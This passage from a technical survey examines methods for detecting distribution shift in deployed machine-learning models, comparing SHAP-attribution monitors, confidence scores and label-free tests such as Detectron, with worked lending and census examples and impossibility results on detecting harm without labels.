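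Mougan and colleagues therefore train g on 1,000 random samples of the reference data, each containing 63.2 percent of the rows, and on 1,000 samples of the new data. For each feature, they compute the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of weights, which is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. When they compared Puerto Rico with California, place of birth had the largest distance for a model that predicts income.

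### Plotting attributions over time

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, had already plotted attributions over time to monitor a model. Their plots show how much each feature contributed to the model's loss instead of its prediction, so a positive value means that the feature made the prediction worse. Calculating the loss requires labels.

The researchers tested the plots on a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They trained it on one year of data and then ran it on the next three. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The error was not visible in the model's average loss, but the plot for room 6 changed clearly at that point.

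The plots also revealed two real problems that had gone unnoticed. A temporary fault in the records system had caused a spike in the plot for general anesthesia. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, helped the model at first but later made it worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the treatment took.

A hospital learns the true duration as soon as a procedure ends, but a lender would have to wait a year or more for the labels to make the same plot. Attributions of the prediction need no labels, but they could miss both the room swap and the change in treatment times. If the two rooms were equally busy, each room's attribution would appear in about as many rows after the swap as before. A change in how long a treatment takes doesn't affect the attributions if the inputs stay the same.

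### Comparing the order of features

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor uses a coarser comparison that needs no labels. It summarizes each dataset's SHAP values, which are Shapley values applied to a model's features, as one attribution per feature and checks whether the features still rank in the same order. Amazon's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists three ways to summarize the rows: the mean absolute value, the median and the mean square.

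The monitor compares the rankings with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that originally served to evaluate search results. Let $f_1,\dots,f_m$ be the features in order of their attributions on the training data, $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ the same features in order of their attributions on live data, and $a(f)$ the training attribution of feature f. Then

$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}.$$

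The divisor $\log_2(i+1)$ grows with i, so lower positions count for less. The score is 1 if the order has not changed. Nigenda and colleagues set the monitor to raise an alert when the score falls below 0.90. They chose this measure so that a feature with a high training attribution affects the score more than a minor feature that falls by the same number of places.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives an example from college admissions. The training attributions are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grade point average (GPA) and 0.05 for class rank. On live data they are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, which reverses the order:

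$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{0.05/1+0.50/1.585+0.70/2}{0.70/1+0.50/1.585+0.05/2}=\frac{0.715}{1.040}=0.69.$$

The live attributions affect the score only through their order. The table below compares this example with two other changes from the same starting point.

| Live attributions (SAT score, GPA, class rank) | Live order | NDCG | Alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | Class rank, GPA, SAT score | 0.69 | Yes |
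| 0.50, 0.70, 0.05 | GPA, SAT score, class rank | 0.93 | No |
| 0.07, 0.05, 0.005 | SAT score, GPA, class rank | 1.00 | No |

In the second row, GPA has replaced SAT score as the most important feature, but the NDCG stays above the threshold. In the third row, every attribution has fallen by 90 percent. The model now gives almost every applicant nearly the same prediction, but the NDCG is still a perfect 1. The explanation shift detector could pick up both changes because it uses the attribution values themselves.

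For some models, no change in the attributions could trigger an alert. If the training attributions are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, even completely reversing the order of the features gives an NDCG of 0.95, which is too high to trigger one. Using mean absolute values also hides changes of sign. If a feature's attribution goes from −0.3 to 0.3 for every applicant, its mean absolute value stays at 0.3.

### What Amazon's monitor offers now

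An operator can cover some of these gaps with separate alarms. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, the monitor also publishes each feature's overall SHAP value, so an alarm on those values could catch the 90 percent fall.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on July 30, 2026, though existing customers can keep using it. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends a set of open-source tools and says they support attribution monitoring, but its instructions cover only data quality, model quality and bias. The suggested replacement for batch predictions tests the inputs and by default raises an alert when more than 30 percent of features have drifted.

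Two 2026 papers try other designs. *FMMO* pairs attributions with a simpler model that approximates the original across the whole dataset, because a feature that contributes modestly to single predictions can still matter in aggregate. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* applies standard detectors for data streams to attributions from models of graphs. One such detector, the Page–Hinkley test, adds up deviations from the running average and raises an alarm when the total gets too large.

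### Choices that change the result

#### Background set

Refreshing the background set can create an apparent shift, as with the payment pause, or hide a real one. Suppose a linear model lowers the log-odds of default by 0.02 for every $1,000 of income, and average income rises from $60,000 to $70,000. Against the old background set, the average income attribution falls from 0 to −0.2. If the operator rebuilds the background set from the new applicants, the average returns to 0. If the spread of incomes is also unchanged, the explanation shift disappears.

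Mougan and colleagues make this mistake in an example meant to show that their detector is more sensitive than NDCG. All features rise by the same amount, and they subtract each dataset's own mean when they compute the attributions. This makes the attribution distributions identical, but they conclude that the distributions differ. Their conclusion is correct if the background stays fixed, because the attributions then shift without changing the order of the features.

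An operator who retrains the model may also want a new background set, and would then need to recalculate the reference attributions with the new model and background.

#### Independent or conditional features

A Shapley calculation can fill in missing features independently of the known ones or conditionally on them. As with the postcode earlier, the conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. A change in postcodes could then set off an alarm even though it affects no predictions, and the detector might identify postcode as the cause.

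Mougan and colleagues compared the two approaches on four prediction tasks with US census data and found almost no difference. For income, the AUROC was 0.736 with both. Both f and g were linear in this test, so the attributions were linear functions of the inputs under either approach, and a linear g can usually extract the same information from both. The result is therefore weak evidence about tree models or neural networks.

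Filling gaps independently can produce combinations of features that never occur in real data, which is one reason to doubt attributions for unfamiliar inputs.

#### Log-odds or probability

A boosted tree classifier adds up the outputs of its trees to get log-odds, then converts the total into a probability. An operator can explain either number. A late payment that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a default probability from 0.02 to 0.05, or from 0.50 to 0.73. A shift among very safe applicants may therefore be obvious in log-odds but barely noticeable in probabilities.

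Explaining the predicted probability is closer to what a lender cares about, but it makes the cause of an alarm harder to find. The effect of a late payment on the probability depends on the applicant's other risks, so a change in incomes can also change the attributions for late payments. Explaining the log-odds avoids this if the model adds up its features' separate effects on the log-odds.

#### Type of detector

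Logistic regression can miss a change in the spread of attributions. Suppose half of the reference applicants have an income attribution of −0.1 and half have 0.1, while half of the new applicants have −0.5 and half have 0.5. The average is 0 in both datasets, and logistic regression gets an AUROC of 0.5. A decision tree can separate the two datasets perfectly by classifying anything below −0.3 or above 0.3 as new.

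More flexible detectors usually need more data, and the flexibility does not always help. When Mougan and colleagues made the detector g more complex, detection improved up to a point and then leveled off. Across 42 pairings of model type and detector type on census income data, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625, so a threshold that suits one pairing may be wrong for another.

### Computing cost

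Calculating exact Shapley values directly means evaluating every subset of features. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. For a model with T trees, at most L leaves per tree and M features, explaining one prediction this way takes on the order of $TLM2^M$ steps.

Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm reduced this to $TLD^2$, where D is the maximum depth of a tree. For each tree, it tracks what share of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf, so it does not have to evaluate the subsets one by one. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each, a depth of 5 and 20 features, the number of steps falls from about 336 billion to 400,000.

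This standard version needs no separate background set. When a feature is missing, it averages over both branches of a split, weighting each by the number of training rows that went down it. These counts stay fixed until someone retrains the model.

To explain probabilities or losses, Lundberg and colleagues use another version that treats features as independent and compares each input with every background row. It takes on the order of TRL steps, where R is the number of background rows. With the 200 rows they used, the example above would take 3.2 million steps, eight times as many as the standard version.

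Methods that work with any model estimate Shapley values by running the model on many altered copies of each input. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that computing precise values this way would take almost two days of processor time for a dataset of 10,745 kidney patient visits, each with 333 features.

LIME, which fits a small linear model around each input, is another option. Mougan and colleagues found that it detected shifts about as well as Shapley values but took far longer than TreeSHAP. Its results can also depend on how the user defines the area around an input. An operator who cannot use TreeSHAP can save time by explaining only a random sample of each batch, but this makes small shifts harder to detect.

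## What attributions can show that confidence cannot

The argument that attributions reveal harmful shift which confidence misses has four premises:

1. Some shifts change attributions but not confidence.
2. Some of these shifts are harmful.
3. Attribution alarms go off more often for harmful shifts than for harmless ones, and the gap is wider than for confidence alarms with the same false-alarm rate.
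4. Attributions add to what an operator already learns from inputs and confidence.

Premises 1 and 2 are only claims that such shifts exist, so one constructed example can establish each of them. Premises 3 and 4 depend on which shifts occur in practice, so they need measurements. The 2022 workshop paper by Mougan and colleagues went almost directly from premise 1 to premise 3. Its experiments, all on synthetic data, tested whether distributions differed, not whether the model made more errors.

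### The order of information

With a fixed model and a fixed background set, the attributions $\phi(x)$ depend only on the input x. By efficiency, they add up to the prediction minus the background average $\phi_0$, so anyone who has the attributions can calculate the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i(x).$$

If f(x) is the log-odds of a two-class model, the confidence follows from it:

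$$C(x) = \max(p,\,1-p), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}.$$

Inputs therefore determine attributions, attributions determine the prediction, and the prediction determines confidence. Each step can lose information but cannot add any. The data-processing inequality makes this precise. As Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, put it, transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish two distributions. Let D be a divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of some quantity on new data is from its distribution on reference data. Then

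$$D(\text{confidence}) \le D(\text{prediction}) \le D(\text{attributions}) \le D(\text{inputs}).$$

The best possible AUROC for telling new rows from reference rows follows the same order. Any detector that uses attributions also uses inputs, because its first step is to calculate Shapley values from them, so the best detector on inputs must do at least as well.

Every prediction shift therefore comes with an explanation shift. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves this in the context of fairness, comparing two social groups instead of reference and new data.

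Information can disappear at each step:

- **From inputs to attributions.** The model may ignore a feature. In a tree model, attributions also stay the same when a value moves without crossing a threshold.
- **From attributions to predictions.** A rise in one attribution can cancel a fall in another.
- **From predictions to confidence.** Default probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 both give a confidence of 0.90.

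*Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) proves, for divergences in general, that a reversible transformation loses no information. For a linear model whose missing features are filled in independently, the attribution of feature i is $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, so dividing by $a_i$ and adding $\mu_i$ recovers the input. If a lender uses logistic regression with a nonzero weight on every feature, the explanations shift exactly when the inputs do.

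Attributions can help detect shift because they remove input changes that the model ignores and can make other changes easier to find. In a 2023 version of their explanation shift paper, Mougan and colleagues argue that attributions are more sensitive than inputs because only attributions contain the model's behavior. They are right that inputs alone give no information about the model, but the operator also has the model and can work out its behavior on any input.

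### Where the order breaks down

#### Models with many classes

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the energy score depend on all the logits, so attributions are sure to reflect a change in either score only if they explain every logit. A model with 10 classes and 20 features needs 200 attributions per input. If an operator explains only the top class, confidence can change when the attributions do not. Suppose an input's logits go from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 3, 3) because of a feature that affects only the second and third classes. The attributions for the first class stay the same, but MSP falls from 0.936 to 0.576.

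Attributions for every class probability are enough to recover MSP but not the energy score, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not the softmax probabilities.

#### Ensembles

Ensemble disagreement depends on models other than the one the operator explains. Suppose a lender's main model ignores the age of an applicant's oldest account, but another model in the ensemble uses it. If account ages change, the two models may start to disagree even though the main model's attributions stay the same. Explaining every model in the ensemble would make the change behind this disagreement visible in the attributions too.

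#### Summaries of attributions

An operator can recover the prediction only from the complete attributions with their signs, not from mean absolute values, rankings or lists of the ten most important features. A monitor that uses one of these summaries can miss a shift that an ordinary test on the predictions would find.

#### Small samples

The order applies to whole populations, but in a finite sample, a test on one number can be more powerful than a test on twenty, because every extra number adds noise.

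Suppose a model has 20 features whose attributions are independent and have equal variance. An operator tests 1,000 new rows against 1,000 reference rows at the 5 percent significance level. The table compares a test on the average prediction with a joint test on the averages of all 20 attributions.

| Shift | Chance that the prediction test detects it | Chance that the attribution test detects it |
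| --- | --- | --- |
| All 20 attributions rise by 0.028 standard deviations | About 80% | About 30% |
| One attribution rises by 0.125 standard deviations | About 10% | About 30% |

The attribution test does better than the prediction test when the change is in one feature, because the other 19 features obscure that change in the prediction. The prediction test does better when many small changes point in the same direction.

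### Changes that cancel out

A small example establishes premise 1. Suppose a lender's model gives the log-odds of repayment as $2x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 for homeowners and $x_2$ is 1 for people with a long credit history. All reference applicants are homeowners with a short history, so the background set contains only the row (1, 0). All new applicants are renters with a long history, so their rows are all (0, 1).

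| | Reference applicants (1, 0) | New applicants (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds of repayment | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence (MSP) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Energy score | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Attributions | (0, 0) | (−2, +2) |

Losing the home lowers the log-odds by 2 and the long history raises them by 2, so the output stays the same. A detector that uses attributions can still separate the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1), while one that uses any score computed from the output can do no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

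Exact cancellation like this must be rare, but partial cancellation is more plausible, and it can leave a prediction shift too small to detect in a modest batch. It could happen when a model has two sources of evidence for the same conclusion. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* describes a graph classifier that can recognize a positive case from either of two substructures. When one erodes, the attributions move to the other while the prediction stays the same.

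The lender still does not know whether the shift is harmful. That depends on how often renters with a long history repay, and the reference data contain no such people.

### Features that the model ignores

If a feature the model ignores changes, only the inputs shift. Mougan and colleagues tested this with a boosted tree model and three independent features. The target was $x_1x_2$ plus noise, so the third feature was irrelevant. When they added 1 to every value of that feature in 50,000 new rows, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected a change in the inputs but not in the attributions or the predictions.

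This is an advantage over tests on inputs, which would raise a false alarm, but not over confidence, which also stays the same when the predictions do not change.

The result also holds only if the joint distribution of the features the model uses stays the same. In an example from the fairness paper by Mougan and colleagues, a model uses only $x_1$, and $x_2$ equals $x_1^2$. If large values of $x_2$ become more common, the attribution of $x_2$ remains zero when missing features are filled in independently of the known ones. But $x_1$ must take extreme values more often, so its attributions spread out. An alarm would be correct, but it would flag only $x_1$.

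As in the earlier postcode example, a feature the model ignores can trigger an alarm by itself if the operator uses conditional attributions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI), yet BMI still received nonzero conditional attributions.

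This problem is smaller for tree models, because TreeSHAP's standard version still assigns zero to any feature on which no tree splits.

For a monitor that should react only to changes in the model's behavior, independent attributions seem the better choice. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this with a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced the top ones with average values, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking used independent attributions.

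#### When an ignored feature matters

A model may ignore a feature because the feature never varied in the training data. Suppose a lender has operated in only one country, so the country feature $x_3$ is 0 for every applicant and the model learns $f(x) = x_1$. The correct output is $x_1 + x_3$, so the model makes no errors as long as $x_3$ is 0.

The lender then expands, and every new applicant has $x_3 = 1$. Each prediction is now too low by 1, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ has the same distribution in both countries, the attributions, predictions and confidence don't change. A test on the inputs would detect the shift.

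Explanation shift detection raises no alarm when the only feature that changes is one the model ignores. This prevents false alarms about phone numbers, but it also prevents a correct alarm about the new country. Of the two features, only the country affects the correct answer, and the model's attributions cannot show that.

*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* also includes a harmful input shift that its main attribution signal missed in all 30 runs. In *FMMO*, false positives rose for protected groups while TreeSHAP's feature ranking stayed stable.

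### Concept shift

Pure concept shift changes none of the quantities in the information order, because they all depend only on the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this by permuting the labels of a test batch. Accuracy fell sharply, but detection stayed at its no-shift level.

In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues drew inputs from one distribution and created two sets of labels, one from $x_1^2x_2$ and the other from $x_1x_2^2$. The attributions differed between the two cases, although the inputs, labels and predictions had the same distributions.

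But they trained a separate model on each set of labels and compared the two models' attributions. Explanation shift requires a fixed model, so this comparison does not measure it. The second model also cannot be trained until the new labels arrive, and by then an operator could use those labels to measure the first model's error. The comparison could still help explain what had changed.

### An interaction between two features

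Another experiment appears to show a large advantage for attributions. Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of independent, normally distributed features with mean 0, and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2. They trained a boosted tree model on the first set to predict the product $x_1x_2$.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature detected no shift, with p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, because the features' individual distributions had not changed. The same test on each feature's attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

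They did not report a test on the predictions. For the exact function $f(x)=x_1x_2$, it would give the same result as the test on attributions. The average of $x_1x_2$ is 0 when neither feature is known. It is still 0 when only one is known, because the other averages 0. Therefore

$$v(\varnothing)=v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=0, \qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1x_2,$$

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]=\tfrac12 x_1x_2,$$

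and $\phi_2$ is the same. Each attribution is half the prediction. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives the same p-value when all values are halved, so the attributions reveal nothing that the predictions do not. A trained model only approximates $x_1x_2$, but the nearly equal p-values for the two attributions fit this explanation.

The change in the predictions is easy to detect. The share of positive products rises from 50 percent when the features are independent to 56.4 percent when their correlation is 0.2. With 50,000 rows in each set, this gap of 6.4 percentage points is more than seven times the test's threshold for significance.

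#### Predictions compared with confidence

If $x_1x_2$ is the log-odds of a classifier, a test on confidence would probably miss this shift. Confidence depends on the size of the log-odds but not on their sign, and the correlation mainly turns negative products into positive ones. The largest gap between the two distributions of MSP is about 0.004, less than half the gap required to detect the shift.

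The attributions therefore have an advantage over MSP here, but an operator can get the same advantage by testing the predicted probability of one class.

#### Attributions compared with inputs

Mougan and colleagues also gradually raised the correlation between the features, using the target $x_1x_2+x_3$. They measured how closely each detector's reading followed this correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. Explanation shift scored 0.99 and a distance between predictions 0.97, while a classifier on the inputs scored 0.18.

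The information order concerns the best possible detector, so the poor result for inputs does not contradict it. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression to detect shifts in the attributions. If they also used it on the inputs, it would have detected little difference, because the features' averages had not changed. A decision tree could detect the new correlation by using both features together.

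Attributions have a practical benefit here because the monitored model has already learned to multiply the two features, and a simple detector can use the result. The predictions offer much of the same benefit, since they also contain the product.

### A change in correlation under a linear model

Mougan and colleagues also use the linear model $f(x)=ax_1+bx_2$ to argue that attributions reveal changes in correlation. The two features are independent in the reference data and have a correlation of ρ in the new data, but each feature's own distribution stays the same. They conclude that each feature's attributions still change.

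This is true only if the operator calculates the new attributions with a new background. To keep the formulas short, suppose both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With conditional attributions, knowing $x_1$ changes the expected value of $x_2$ to $\rho x_1$, and vice versa:

$$v(\varnothing)=0, \quad v(\{1\})=ax_1+b\rho x_1, \quad v(\{2\})=bx_2+a\rho x_2, \quad v(\{1,2\})=ax_1+bx_2.$$

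The Shapley value of the first feature is then

$$\phi_1=ax_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(bx_1-ax_2).$$

In this formula, ρ comes from the background, not from the applicant. If the background remains the reference data, ρ is 0 and $\phi_1=ax_1$. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have the same distribution in both datasets, so does each of their attributions.

The second term appears only if the operator re-estimates the correlation from the new data, as Mougan and colleagues do in the appendix to the 2023 version. Suppose a = b = 1 and an applicant has features (1, −1). The attributions are (1, −1) with the reference background and (1.5, −1.5) with a new background in which ρ is 0.5. The applicant, the model and the prediction of 0 are the same in both cases, so this part of the change comes from the monitoring procedure.

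Chen and colleagues show that changing the assumed correlation between features redistributes the attributions among them. For the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ and the input (1, 1, 1), the attributions are 1, 2 and 3 if the features are independent. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ become correlated, their conditional attributions move closer together, and both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

Independent attributions avoid this problem because they do not use correlations. For a linear model, they always equal $a_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives the same formula for conditional attributions when the features are independent. The two kinds of attribution differ when features are correlated, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains.

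With the background fixed, a test on the predictions is better than separate tests on the attributions. If a = b = 1, the variance of the prediction is 2 + 2ρ, so it rises from 2 to 3 when ρ goes from 0 to 0.5. Tests on single attributions would detect no change. A logistic regression on both attributions would also miss the shift, because their averages are still 0. A more flexible detector could find it from the two attributions jointly.

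### The harmless swap

Mougan and colleagues give another example in which attributions change but predictions do not. In the reference data, $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, these ranges are swapped. The features are independent, the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, and the model has learned $f(x)=x_1+x_2$.

The predictions have the same distribution before and after, because the sum does not depend on which feature is larger. (The paper describes this distribution as uniform between 1 and 3, but the sum of two independent uniform variables has a triangular distribution with a peak at 2. This does not affect the argument.) If the sum is the log-odds of a classifier, the distribution of confidence stays the same too.

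With the reference background, the attributions are $x_1-0.5$ and $x_2-1.5$:

| | Reference data | New data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | −0.5 to 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| Prediction | 1 to 3, average 2 | 1 to 3, average 2 |

The two sets of attributions do not overlap, so the detector's AUROC is 1. But the model is as accurate as before, because its formula is correct for the new data and the only remaining error is the noise. The alarm is therefore false if harm means a higher error rate.

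As in the income example earlier, the shift would disappear if the operator rebuilt the background set from the new data.

#### Linear models and trees

Mougan and colleagues report that this pattern also appeared in an experiment with 50,000 samples. They say the models in these experiments were boosted trees, but the result looks like that of a linear model.

The reference data contain no $x_1$ above 1 and no $x_2$ below 1. A tree model trained on them would therefore treat every new $x_1$ as just under 1 and every new $x_2$ as just over 1, and would predict about 2 for every row. A test on the predictions would easily distinguish these values from the original spread between 1 and 3.

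The swap would harm the tree model's accuracy. Apart from noise, the correct answers still vary around 2 with a variance of 1/6, so the mean squared error would rise by about 1/6. The same input shift can therefore be harmless and invisible in one model's predictions but harmful and visible in another's.

#### When the alarm is useful anyway

An operator may care about more than accuracy. The fairness paper by Mougan and colleagues uses a similar swap to show that a model can give two social groups the same distribution of scores even when the attributions differ. In the paper's example, one feature is uniform and the other is normal in the first group, and the reverse is true in the second.

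They regard this as unequal treatment, whether or not the model's errors increase. An alarm would be correct for an auditor who uses that definition but false for someone monitoring accuracy.

### The harmful twin

A small change to the swap makes it harmful. Keep the same model, reference data and new data, but let the correct answer be

$$y=\min(x_1,1)+x_2,$$

plus noise. The first feature now stops mattering above 1. For example, extra savings might make a borrower safer only up to a certain amount.

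In the reference data, $x_1$ never exceeds 1, so the correct answer is still $x_1+x_2$ and the model is exactly right. In the new data, $x_1$ always exceeds 1. The correct answer is $1+x_2$, but the model still predicts $x_1+x_2$, so each prediction is too high by $x_1-1$. This excess is uniform between 0 and 1, and the added mean squared error is

$$\int_0^1 u^2\,du=\frac13.$$

This is a harmful shift for any tolerance below 1/3. The relation between inputs and correct answers does not change, so this is covariate shift rather than concept shift. The training data did not include the region where the model's formula is wrong.

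| | Harmless swap | Harmful twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer, apart from noise | $x_1+x_2$ | $\min(x_1,1)+x_2$ |
| Average of $x_1$ | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Average attribution of $x_1$ | Rises from 0 to 1 | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| Average attribution of $x_2$ | Falls from 0 to −1 | Falls from 0 to −1 |
| Distribution of predictions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Added mean squared error | 0 | 1/3 |

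The harmful twin establishes premise 2. The attributions change completely and the model's error rises, but the distribution of predictions stays the same. A monitor that uses only predictions or confidence would miss the shift, while the explanation shift detector would flag it.

But the detector would raise the same alarm for the harmless swap. Both cases have the same labelled reference data, and therefore the same trained model. They also have the same new inputs, so every quantity that an operator can compute without new labels must have the same distribution in both. For example, an ensemble's members might disagree more when $x_1$ exceeds 1, but they would do so equally in both cases.

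No threshold can solve this. A detector that raises an alarm for 5 percent of batches from the harmless swap will also raise one for 5 percent of batches from its harmful counterpart. If it always catches the harmful shift, it also always raises a false alarm on the harmless one. General impossibility theorems extend this point well beyond a single pair of cases.

The homeowner example also has a version in which the shift lowers accuracy. The model predicts repayment for everyone with a confidence of 0.88. Suppose 88 percent of the reference applicants repay. If 88 percent of the renters with a long credit history also repay, accuracy stays at 88 percent, but if only 60 percent of them do, it falls to 60 percent. In both cases, the attributions are (−2, +2) and average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 88 percent.

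An operator needs new labels or knowledge from outside the data to tell the twins apart. For example, a lender who knows that extra savings stop reducing risk above a certain amount would have good reason to worry about the swap. The attributions could help this lender by showing that the model now relies heavily on savings, but they cannot show whether that reliance is a mistake.

Premises 1 and 2 are therefore true, but premise 3 does not follow from them. An attribution alarm is evidence of harm only if the shifts that trigger it are harmful more often than other shifts. How often the triggering shifts are harmful depends on the model and on which shifts occur after deployment.

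## Harm without labels: what cannot be detected and what assumptions buy

The harmless swap and its harmful counterpart produce identical unlabeled data, so no detector can tell them apart without labels. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that any method for estimating accuracy on new data without labels depends on an assumption about the shift. Several detectors are designed to detect harm directly, and they differ mainly in the assumption they rely on.

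### The impossibility theorem

Suppose an operator knows the exact distribution of inputs and correct answers on reference data, $p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)$, and the exact distribution of the new inputs, $p_{\text{new}}(x)$, which is more than any finite sample could provide. Garg and colleagues prove that the operator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, determines a unique $p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)$, the distribution of correct answers given a new input.

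The relation and the inputs together determine the error of every classifier. Conversely, if two different relations, A and B, both fit everything the operator knows, there is a classifier whose error the operator cannot determine. It predicts 0 wherever A makes the answer 1 more likely than B does, and 1 wherever A makes it less likely. It makes more errors if A is true than if B is true, but the operator's data are the same in both cases.

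The word "arbitrary" matters because measuring some models' accuracy requires less information. If a lender's model predicts repayment for everyone, its accuracy is the share of applicants who repay. The lender needs to know only that share, not each applicant's risk, but still needs labels or an assumption to find it.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied the related problem of learning a good model for new data from labeled reference data and unlabeled new data. They analyzed which similarities between the two distributions a learner needs, including whether the input distributions must be close and whether some classifier in the chosen class must do well on both. Garg and colleagues cite this work as showing that no method can find the best predictor from such data without further assumptions. Their own theorem implies that measuring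 a model's accuracy is, in general, as hard as finding the best predictor.

#### Two shifts with the same inputs

Garg and colleagues also show that no single method can work for every kind of shift. They compare covariate shift with *label shift*, in which the share of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

For example, suppose a lending model predicts default for applicants with a late payment and repayment for everyone else. The share of applicants with a late payment then rises from 20 to 35 percent.

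| | Reference data | New data under covariate shift | New data under label shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants with a late payment | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Default rate with a late payment | 60% | 60% | 86% |
| Default rate without one | 10% | 10% | 31% |
| Model's error rate | 16% | 20.5% | 25% |

The covariate shift and the label shift produce the same unlabeled data, but if the tolerance is five percentage points, only the label shift is harmful.

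#### Consequences for both families of detectors

Confidence scores, ensemble disagreement and attributions depend only on the inputs, so their joint distribution is the same in the last two columns of the table. The theorem applies even to attributions, which use the model's internals, because the missing information is about the world.

Despite the theorem, an operator may still be able to detect that the inputs have changed, and a detector may still be useful for the shifts that usually occur in a particular field. Average thresholded confidence gave good estimates on many benchmarks, even though the theorem implies it must fail on some shifts. Attributions might likewise track harm well in some settings, but only experiments with labels can show that.

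### What covariate shift makes possible

If an operator can assume covariate shift, and every kind of new input also appears in the reference data, the new error follows from the old labels:

$$R_{\text{new}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\,\text{loss}(x,y)\right].$$

Each reference error is weighted by how common inputs like it are now relative to the reference data. In the lending example, misclassified applicants with a late payment make up 8 percent of reference applicants, and misclassified applicants without one make up another 8 percent. The weights are 35/20 = 1.75 for the first group and 65/80 = 0.8125 for the second, so the new error rate is 8 × 1.75 + 8 × 0.8125 = 20.5 percent. Under label shift, a similar formula weights the errors by class and gives 25 percent.

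The formula does not work for the twins, even though both are covariate shifts. All their new inputs lie outside the range of the reference data, so there are no reference errors to reweight.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples needed to learn a model for new data can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million possible inputs.

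### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test that looks for other classifiers that do about as well as the deployed model on reference data but give different answers on the new sample. The test does not estimate accuracy, but if such classifiers are easy to find, the reference data are not enough to determine which answers are right.

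The test assumes covariate shift and works as follows:

1. Start from the deployed classifier and continue training a copy of it on the original labeled data. Add a second loss that rewards the copy for disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the new sample.
2. Stop before the copy's performance on held-out reference data falls by more than 5 percent.
3. Set aside the new inputs on which the copy disagrees, and train another copy to disagree on the rest. Use up to five copies.
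4. Record the share of new inputs on which at least one copy disagrees.
5. Repeat the procedure on 100 random samples of held-out reference data of the same size. Raise an alarm if the share for the new sample is higher than in 95 percent of these runs.

The second loss has a small weight. With 50 new inputs, each disagreement counts for 1/51 as much as a correct answer on the training data, so all 50 together count for less than one correct training answer. A copy should therefore learn to disagree only where disagreeing does not conflict with the training data.

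A second version of Detectron averages the outputs of the copies and the original classifier, then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the entropy of these averages on new and reference inputs.

#### Results with 10 to 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues used three shifts that substantially reduced accuracy: newly collected photos in the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tissue slides from a different hospital, and heart patients from different health systems. The table shows the share of 100 shifted samples that each method detected, first with 10 inputs per sample and then with 50. Each method had a 5 percent false-positive rate on unshifted data.

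| Method | New photos | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on softmax outputs | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Disagreement in an ordinary ensemble | 23%, 74% | 10%, 13% | 2%, 32% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% | 13%, 64% |
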